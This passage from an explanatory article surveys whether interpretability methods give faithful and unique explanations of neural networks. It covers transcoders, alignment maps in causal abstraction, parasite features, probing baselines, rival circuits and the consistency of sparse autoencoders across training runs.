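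Changing the mechanism's internal parts exposes the difference. When x is 3, switching off the network's neuron for positive values makes the output 0, while switching off the skip transcoder's latent makes it −3. Jacobian matching can rule out substitutes that react differently to small changes in the input, but researchers can detect some unfaithful substitutes only by intervening on the network's internal parts.

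### Does matching every layer leave room for a different mechanism?

Olah also gives a reason to worry less. A transcoder replaces one layer at a time, and each is trained to reproduce the network's actual activations at that point. If two sorting programs had to hold the same list in memory after every operation, they would very likely be the same program. The insertion and merging programs described earlier would hold different lists almost at once. Similarly, transcoders that match a network after every layer can't be computing the output in a wholly different way.

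This is a good argument about computations that run through many layers, but the absolute-value network has only one. Its transcoder receives the right input and produces the right output, but it uses the memorising latent to get from one to the other. Matching every layer's output restricts what passes between layers, but not how each layer computes its output. In a language model such as Google's Gemma 3 4B, a single MLP has 10,240 neurons acting at once, and a transcoder can divide their combined effect in many ways.

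Some tools also give up part of the restriction. The latents in a cross-layer transcoder read from one layer and write to the outputs of that layer and several later ones, which shortens explanations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests this design on a toy network that computes whether a ≠ b and c ≠ d are both true. The network makes the two comparisons in its first layer and combines them in its second. Under enough sparsity pressure, the transcoder reproduced every output but did not show the intermediate step, because its first-layer latents wrote the final answer directly and its second-layer latents went unused.

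One wide layer can imitate two in this way because of universal approximation, the same property that seemed to guarantee a complete explanation. The resulting explanation is false even though the outputs match.

### Transcoders and the network's own neurons

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a large language model, so researchers can only test faithfulness indirectly. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary update from Anthropic, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace in an 18-layer model. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Transcoders seemed to become less faithful as they grew, which counts against the hope that larger dictionaries come closer to the truth. Sparsity may be part of the cause. A transcoder with 50 active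 latents reacts to small changes in at most 50 directions, while the MLP it replaces may react in many more.

They also describe transcoder latents that act like entries in an addition table, such as one for "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", meaning that the sum ends in 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation covers many sums. If so, the table gives the right answers but doesn't capture the structure that produces them in the model, much like the memorising latent.

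Another way to check a transcoder is to compare its latents with the network's neurons. Researchers had largely abandoned neurons as units of explanation, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested them again in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers". When they kept about 200 neurons and set the rest to their average values, the model preferred the correct verb almost as strongly as before. Explanations built from SAE latents were no sparser. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used an MLP's outputs instead of its hidden neurons, which made the explanations about 100 times larger.

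Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, then asked what transcoders add. They examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for "neuron-like" latents, whose input weights and dictionary vector both closely match those of a single neuron. In one transcoder, two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 9% of the latents were neuron-like, and they accounted for 64% of all latent activations. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the figures were 37% and 83%. In most of the models, neuron-like latents made up a smaller share of activations in the earlier layers.

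The neuron-like latents also accounted for nearly all of the measured faithfulness. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron-like latents alone scored about the same, and all the other latents together scored about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the original MLP with only its most active neurons kept, matching the number of active latents in the transcoder. In late layers, it scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder. So a limit on the number of active parts can't fully explain the transcoder's low score.

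This comparison favors neuron-like latents, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons. A low score could also partly reflect the blurring that Olah describes. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In one training setup, the input weights of the latents that were not neuron-like had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values, while unrelated vectors of that length would score close to zero. Training is unlikely to have fitted such latents closely to the network's mechanism.

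The result varies with the training method, though. With a second method, about 67,000 of 262,000 latents reappeared when training started from different random numbers, and at most 13,000 of those were neuron-like. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the rest. Transcoders also detect word pairs that single neurons miss. For each of 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the latent and the neuron that best detected it. The text that activated the latent most strongly contained the pair in 76% of cases, compared with 0% for the neuron. It is still unknown whether Gemma itself uses such pairs as units.

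The most telling experiment in the paper uses a substitute that could have been an exact copy. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new MLP to imitate the MLP in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, giving it the same design and the same 10,240 neurons but random starting weights:

| Neurons in the new MLP | Explained variance | Original neurons with a close match |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 0.977 | 72.6% |
| 1,280 | 0.848 | 0.9% |

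Even at full width, with almost perfect outputs, the substitute had no close counterpart for more than a quarter of the original neurons. At one eighth of the width, its outputs were still fairly accurate, but hardly any of the original neurons remained. The substitute was trained without a sparsity penalty, so sparsity pressure is not the only reason a substitute can end up with different parts.

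A copy can reproduce a neuron's effect without having a matching neuron. One original neuron responds to opening brackets around asides. No neuron in a copy with 2,560 neurons matched it, but neurons for dashes, commas and digits together pushed the output in roughly the right direction at roughly the right times. The copy would therefore mislead anyone who wanted to know how Gemma handles brackets.

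### Taking the weights apart

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the network's own weight matrices into simple pieces instead of fitting a new function to each layer. Each piece reads one direction in the incoming activation and writes one direction in the output. The pieces, plus a small remainder, must add up to the original weights. A second network estimates which pieces matter for each token.

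They regard accurate outputs as necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness, so they also require that the network's predictions stay almost unchanged when any combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces is removed, wholly or partly. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both could wrongly pass as unimportant in a test that removes all such pieces at once. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so both count as important under the stricter test. This test should also discourage pieces that memorise, like the latent in Olah's experiment. The weights contain nothing that corresponds to such a piece, so other pieces would have to cancel it, and all of them would then count as important.

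Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 per token. They then searched for the most damaging removals that the requirement allows, and measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions had collapsed. They argue that complete robustness to such a search is not necessarily desirable. Even so, some combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces do matter, and finding them takes a longer search.

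## Can a flexible enough method fit any explanation to any network?

Causal abstraction is a framework for deciding whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network implemented the algorithm. They usually have to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables before they can copy anything. If they accept any translation, every algorithm that solves a task passes the test on almost any network that solves it, even though the test seems stricter than comparing outputs.

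### Swapping values between two inputs

In one task, the inputs are a, b, c and d, and the goal is to decide whether (a = b) = (c = d). The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Psychologists use versions of this task to test whether children and animals can recognise a relation between relations. One natural algorithm works out whether a equals b and whether c equals d, stores the two results as variables, and compares them.

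As Geiger, Harding and Icard show in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a small ReLU network can implement this algorithm. In a version of their example where every input is 0 or 1, the first layer has four neurons:

ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(c − d), ReLU(d − c)

The first two add up to p, which is 0 if a equals b and 1 if it doesn't. The last two add up to q, which does the same for c and d. The later layers compute

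y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99·(p + q))

which is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 means yes.

For a base input of (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the neurons hold 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the answer is no. For a second input, the source, which is (1, 0, 1, 1), the neurons hold 1, 0, 0 and 0. Copying the source's values for the first two neurons into the base run gives 1, 0, 0 and 1. This makes p and q both 1 and y zero, so the answer changes to yes. The algorithm's answer would also change to yes if its first variable switched from "same" to "different" while the second stayed at "different", because the two variables would then agree.

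Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

In trained networks, a variable rarely corresponds to its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no set of neurons corresponded to either variable, but rotating the activations onto new axes revealed both. This rotation is an example of an alignment map, φ. To make a swap, researchers apply φ to both activations, copy the chosen entries from one result to the other, and use φ⁻¹ to turn the mixture back into an activation. The network then continues computing from that activation.

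The usual way to find φ is distributed alignment search, which trains φ by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. A high IIA on new swaps then counts as evidence that the network implements the algorithm, but because φ was trained to produce such matches, the strength of this evidence depends on how flexible φ is.

### A map for every algorithm

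Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, let φ be any invertible function and proved that the test becomes trivial. Their Theorem 1 makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that makes the network give it, without a tie.
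4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron and still leave one spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map with an IIA of 100%.

The equality task shows how the proof works. Suppose a network that solves it has a three-neuron layer with a different activation for each of the 16 inputs. (The small network above doesn't qualify, because its activation is the same for all inputs in which both pairs match.) Reading each input as a binary number makes the base 13 and the source 11. Let φ turn the base's activation into (13, 13, 13) and the source's into (11, 11, 11), with one entry for each variable and one spare. Each entry identifies the whole input, so it can stand for any variable.

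Copying the first entry from the source to the base gives (11, 13, 13). No input produces this list, so we can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. The first pair differs in input 11 and the second pair differs in input 13, so the algorithm predicts yes. We pick an unused activation for which the network outputs yes, and let φ⁻¹ send the list there. Of the 4,096 possible lists, 16 come from real inputs, and we can handle the other 4,080 the same way.

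Sutter and colleagues extend this to infinitely many inputs and to algorithms whose variables are spread over several layers. Because networks are continuous, infinitely many activations produce each answer, so each mixed list can have its own activation and φ remains invertible.

The resulting map is a lookup table with the algorithm built into it. The network supplies only a distinct activation for each input and some activation for each answer. The same construction works, with different table entries, for a different algorithm, such as one that stores a copy of *a* and then works out the answer in a single step.

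The second of the five assumptions matters most, because no map can recover information that a layer has discarded. Language models seem to meet it. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets it with probability 1, if we ignore numerical rounding.

Theorem 1 is an existence result, like the universal approximation theorems, and it doesn't limit how complicated φ can be. The map in the proof can be wildly discontinuous, but a continuous one is enough for any finite set of inputs, because a continuous invertible function in two or more dimensions can move finitely many points to any distinct new positions.

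If a perfect alignment map exists for every algorithm, finding one gives no reason to prefer that algorithm to its rivals. The guarantee that a match exists was supposed to count in the method's favor, but it makes a match uninformative. When the alignment map is unrestricted, a failure to find a match can only come from the search.

### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

A proof about all invertible functions might have little relevance to trainable maps, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. With the identity map, they left activations unchanged and searched for suitable neurons. The linear map rotates the activations, and the non-linear map passes them through a reversible neural network.

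For the equality task, each of a, b, c and d was a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 neurons. It answered more than 99% of questions correctly. Identity maps generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA for the two-comparison algorithm was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the two comparisons are separate early on and then merge. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so this apparent finding disappeared.

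The most flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case, because such a network can't solve the task. But these tests include only runs with a swap, and after a swap φ⁻¹ can push the network towards an answer that the map itself computed.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew the right explanation. They used a task that two algorithms can solve, because "(A and B) or (B and C)" always has the same value as "B and (A or C)". They trained one network to store the first algorithm's intermediate results in its second layer. With linear maps, that algorithm scored perfectly in this layer and the other scored about 0.75. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. When they trained a network to use the second algorithm instead, that algorithm scored higher with linear maps, but both scored perfectly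 with non-linear maps.

Language models behaved similarly. Sutter and colleagues used indirect object identification, in which a model reads a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one variable records whether the giver was named first or second. If researchers copy that variable from a text where the giver was named first, the model should answer "Kristi" instead.

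They tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task. Before any training, non-linear maps had perfect IIA at all four sizes. After training, they could still align the algorithm with the two small models that can't do the task, though less accurately. The largest model began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout training. Simpler maps reached that level only as training went on, and linear maps came close only at the end.

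Some searches failed. The researchers repeated the test on versions of the largest model trained from five different random starts, and the search failed on one version that had learned the task. On the equality task, the algorithm that stores a copy of *a* had an IIA of around 50% with every kind of map, which is roughly what guessing achieves on a yes-or-no question.

A suitable map should exist for the copying algorithm, too. When trained on 1,000 swaps, a non-linear map got more than 99% of them right, but when trained on 1.28 million, it got no more than 55% of them right. The activations still contained *a*, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activation, but inputs with the same two comparison results could have very similar activations. In the third layer, the closest activations were about 0.0003 apart for inputs with the same results and 0.015 apart for inputs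 with different results. The comparison results were therefore easy to read from the trained network's activations, while *a* was very hard to read. A map of limited power can reveal something about a network by failing, which an unlimited map can't do.

### The earlier dispute over probes

Researchers had already faced this trade-off between fit and flexibility with probes, small trained classifiers. A probe that could read parts of speech from a language model's activations might have learned to do so itself, rather than revealing grammar that the model had learned. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels "walk" as a verb simply because it recognises the word.

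*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect this. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and researchers train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes predicted parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks did, and were more selective. They argued that a probe's results depend on its own abilities as well as on the representations it is given.

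Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to control tasks. In a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label and the task hardly resembles language. Their more basic objection was that if a probe is meant to measure how much information activations carry about grammar, a weaker probe measures it less well. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do, whatever the network has learned.

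Theorem 1, which Pimentel also co-authored, relies on the same assumption. In both cases, whether the information is present is a trivial question, because a network that loses no information still contains all of it. The remaining question is how easily an extractor can recover the information, and any answer has to account for the extractor's complexity.

Pimentel and colleagues altered the activations instead of the labels for their baseline, but *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argued that the two approaches are equivalent if the alteration is random. Information is also hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, as *Bird's Eye* (2021) points out, so measuring it could not easily replace measuring accuracy.

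Control tasks can also give misleading results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributed the contradiction to the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

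In 2020, Voita and Titov offered another solution, measuring description length. This is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The message contains a description of the probe and corrections for its mistakes. A probe that memorises needs a long description, so its complexity counts against it in the same unit as its errors.

This is an attractive way to judge alignment maps too, but it would not automatically exclude the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof. That map has a fairly short description. It identifies the input, runs the algorithm, and chooses an activation that gives the right answer. A limit on complexity would have to be tight enough to prevent the map from running the algorithm itself, and the length of a description depends on the language used to write it.

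Probing researchers never settled how to balance accuracy against complexity, and Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for alignment maps. Researchers still use control tasks. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared 50 probes with copies trained on shuffled labels, and all 50 did better than their copies. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied control tasks to alignment maps in 2024. Such a comparison can show that a map would also have fitted nonsense, which IIA alone cannot show.

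### Is it enough to allow only linear maps?

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, as most work on causal abstraction does. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them, because a linear map can't assign each mixed list its own destination. In the experiments, the IIA of linear maps also followed the largest Pythia model's progress on the task more closely than the IIA of non-linear maps did. But Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify the intuition that this favours linear maps. The IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so linear maps too may have learned part of the task.

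Using a linear map also assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. The map may miss a variable that is stored non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and colleagues, that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks use a vector's direction to store a symbol and its length to store the symbol's position in the sequence. Several symbols can then share a direction, and no rotation separates them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, but searches that use only linear maps would be unlikely to find one.

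Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, but unrestricted non-linear maps can find variables that it doesn't use.

In a follow-up from November 2026, some of the same researchers showed that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider an absurd rule: write "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. Suppose that an activation has an entry g, which is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman" but has no influence on the verb. Another entry, n, decides the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. Now take this linear map and its inverse:

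φ(g, n) = (g, n − g)

φ⁻¹(u, v) = (u, v + u)

The activation for "the man" is (−1, −1), which φ turns into (−1, 0). Copying the first entry from "the woman" gives (1, 0), and φ⁻¹ turns this into (1, 1). n is now positive, so the network writes "are". The swap in the other direction produces "is". n changed only because φ⁻¹ added u to it, but this makes gender appear to control the verb.

The follow-up paper calls such a false variable a parasite feature. It proves that an invertible linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs into two tight enough groups and another direction steers the output. The two directions can be unrelated. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

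In Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear step on two dimensions was enough to make a subject's gender control the verb. Nobody would propose that rule, so the mistake is harmless. The second experiment is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and its algorithm might have a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

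Earlier researchers couldn't find this variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map did. Deleting the two dimensions that the map found lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random pairs of dimensions. This is strong evidence against the supposed carry variable, though not conclusive, since networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The model may still represent carrying in some other way, perhaps a non-linear one.

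Another check was to see where the network's ordinary activations lie. For real subject-verb agreement, the activations of singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the two groups of inputs differed along one direction, while the output changed along a perpendicular one. The swaps worked by moving activations in a way that the network does not use for this purpose.

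Tighter limits exclude some of these maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations with linear maps, both from the activations and back to them, that can't lengthen any vector. This rule would exclude the map in the gender example, which lengthens some vectors by 62%. Rotations never lengthen vectors, so the rule allows them, but they can still produce parasite features. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also notes that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm under every matching intervention does not by itself show where in the network each variable is.

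### Testing a map on new cases

A lookup table is useless for entries it doesn't have, so perhaps we should trust a map more if it works on inputs unlike those used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. In their main language-model experiment, the test texts were new but could contain the same names as the training texts. They repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model, using entirely different names in the test texts. Even complex maps no longer worked on the untrained model, while on the trained model non-linear maps were still perfect and linear ones did fairly well.

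This is the paper's best evidence that the test can be fixed, because changing the names let the test distinguish a model that can do the task from one that can't. The result also suggests that the maps for untrained models had memorised how particular names appear in the activations.

But it matters how the test inputs are new. In the equality task, every test input was a new list of random numbers, and flexible maps still scored over 80% on an untrained network. A map, like a network, can learn a general rule for comparing numbers, and that rule will work on new numbers even though it is in the map and not the network. The maps that fitted both logical algorithms equally well were also tested on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tried only one algorithm on the language models, so nobody knows whether new names would also have exposed a wrong algorithm on the trained model.

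Averages can also hide failures. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) takes a trained rotation, tries swaps between all pairs in a sample of inputs, and links two inputs if the swap works in both directions. The links show which inputs an alignment covers. This helps when the map is simple, but a map as flexible as the one in Theorem 1 would link every pair.

Geiger and colleagues give generalisation a central role in their reply to Theorem 1, which they compare to older arguments in philosophy. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then ordinary objects implement practically every computation. John Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running a word processor. David Chalmers and others answered that the object's parts must also have the right causes and effects. Theorem 1 shows that this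 requirement isn't enough, because the alignment maps in the proof satisfy it and the result is still trivial.

Geiger and colleagues accept this conclusion in a minimal sense. A network does implement every algorithm that Theorem 1 aligns with it, because the map gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that all such alignments are explanatory. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in untested situations or after further training.

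Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child really uses the two-comparison algorithm, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also be able to do the task with arrows. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle unusual versions of a task, such as judging whether a price in Turkish lira lies between two numbers. An alignment that doesn't reflect how the network works would be unlikely to help with such predictions.

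This reply preserves causal abstraction as a definition, but it makes IIA much weaker evidence. A score of 100% shows that a map exists and that training found it. To learn whether the network uses the algorithm, researchers need to test a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as that deleting the supposed carry variable will ruin the model's addition.

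## Can incompatible explanations fit one network equally well?

In statistics, a model's parameters are identifiable if enough data would determine their values. In the model y = a·b·x, if y is always 6 times x, then a and b could be 2 and 3, or they could be 1 and 6. Every pair with the same product makes the same predictions, so the product is identifiable, but no amount of data would determine a and b individually.

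Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers use to judge explanations. They call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that interchange interventions can't single out an algorithm if alignment maps may be arbitrarily complicated. But incompatible explanations also occur when the candidates are so simple that a computer can check all of them.

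### Which differences are harmless?

Reordering a layer's neurons changes its tables of weights but not how it works. The same is true of rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights, because for any c above zero,

ReLU(c·a·x)·(b/c) = ReLU(a·x)·b

Like a and b in the statistical example, the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are not identifiable, but no reasonable account of how the network works depends on their separate sizes.

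SAEs have the same symmetries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) therefore ignores the order of the latents when comparing two SAEs. Standard SAE training removes the freedom to rescale by giving every dictionary vector the same length.

Apart from such changes, a network's function often determines its weights. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved this for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, which apply a smooth S-shaped function, if no neuron is redundant. Two such networks that compute the same function can differ only by reordering the neurons or flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. In 2020 David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed that the weights of a deep ReLU network can often be worked out from its outputs alone. The function bends wherever a neuron switches on or off, and they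 traced these bends to recover the weights up to reordering and rescaling.

Interpretability researchers already have the weights, though. Their difficulty is that a single set of weights may support several explanations.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a small network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They then searched for explanations in two ways that researchers also use on large networks.

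The first way starts by finding a circuit, which is a part of the network that can do the task without the rest. Méloux and colleagues checked every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they tried to label every neuron with a logic gate such as AND or OR. They chose a threshold for the neuron, counted activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0, and checked whether some gate turned the preceding neurons' 0s and 1s into the right result. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

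The second way starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. The researchers tried two formulas for XOR and tested each proposed mapping with interchange interventions. Both formulas had mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. After discarding redundant variants, the researchers counted 159 minimal mappings with that score.

Another network of the same design, in which one circuit has 24 valid sets of labels, shows how so many can arise. A neuron in the circuit's second hidden layer has three levels of activation: lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when they differ. With a threshold of 0.777, the neuron appears to compute "not both", and the output neuron has to finish the calculation. With a threshold of 0.987, it appears to compute XOR, and the output neuron only has to copy the answer.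 Both labels fit the activations perfectly, but they place the end of the calculation in different layers.

Many of the other differences are much less interesting. Some combinations of values never reach the later neurons, yet two gates that differ only on one of those combinations count as different labels. For instance, "OR" and "copy the first value" both fit the neuron above with the same threshold. If we ignore such differences, the 24 sets shrink to six. Similarly, of 56 XOR formulas that the researchers tried on this network, four had perfect mappings, but these form two pairs whose members differ only in whether some values count as 0 or 1. The huge totals therefore overstate the number of serious rivals, though more than one explanation remains.

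Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that contained most of the network.

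Training a network on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the network learned more logic gates in parallel, up to four, and showed no clear change beyond that. This makes sense because a network with more to do has less spare capacity that an explanation can leave out or relabel. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the number of valid sets of labels per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400.

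They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST images. They couldn't list all of its circuits, so they searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that worked. Each of these can be combined with any circuit in the earlier layers that does its own part correctly. At least one such circuit exists, because the definition allows the whole of the earlier layers to count as a circuit. But the 3,209 circuits differ only in the last few neurons, so we learn little from them about most of the network.

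These small networks show that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, since one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, but we can't infer from them how many explanations a language model has. Language models are far larger, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also perform far more tasks, which should reduce it. XOR also has only four inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

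### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can check every subset of a small group of neurons, though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the first step, here the country. Qwen3-1.7B then answered "France" instead of "Paris".

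Across three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, replacing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer for 28 of 32 questions. Replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the preference had one to eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the preference on their own. This happened more often when the model had been unsure of its original answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

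These results are consistent with each other, because two separate groups of four neurons can each be enough to change the answer. But they rule out the stronger claim, which researchers easily make by mistake, that one such group is *the* mechanism behind the answer.

Different circuits may also be different descriptions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. They ran a standard circuit-finding algorithm on sequences of tokens at several frequencies, from rare to common, and obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger, so it looked as if the models had separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

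But when the researchers tested each circuit on the other kinds of token, the differences between circuits mostly didn't matter. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance on their own. Even repeated searches with tokens of similar frequency found different connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm finds one of many interchangeable circuits each time. To check their tests, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that different components handled each rule. The tests detected this difference, so they can distinguish separate mechanisms from superficial variation.

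Some alternative circuits fail this kind of test. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuits it compared were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to measure in each case whether a difference is harmless, and comparing lists of neurons or connections isn't enough.

### SAEs that differ only in their random start

A simple way to test whether an SAE's explanation is unique is to train the same SAE twice from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity within pairs, once comparing input weights and once comparing dictionary vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each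 time.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Using more SAEs helped only a little. With nine versions of the Pythia SAE, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and someone who had trained only the other SAE would not have found it.

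Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. If a network had one true set of features that a wide enough SAE would find, larger dictionaries should overlap more. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think this is too pessimistic. They also pair up latents, but they report the average cosine similarity of all pairs instead of counting those above a threshold. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents for each input, scored 0.80. Latents with similar dictionary vectors also had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of paired latents' descriptions from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.3 for the group of pairs with the most similar vectors and 1.7 for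 the group with the least similar.

An average of 0.80 is compatible with a sizeable minority of latents matching poorly, and it is close to a best case, since Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. The most frequently active latents had an average similarity of 0.96, but the rarest had only 0.51. This matters for safety because anyone looking for an unusual and dangerous behaviour is likely to depend on rare latents.

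Low agreement between two SAEs doesn't always mean that either is wrong. Song and colleagues generated artificial activations from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents on them. The SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but 0.77 against each other. Because there were twice as many latents as features, each SAE had several acceptable candidates for a feature and room for latents that the other didn't have.

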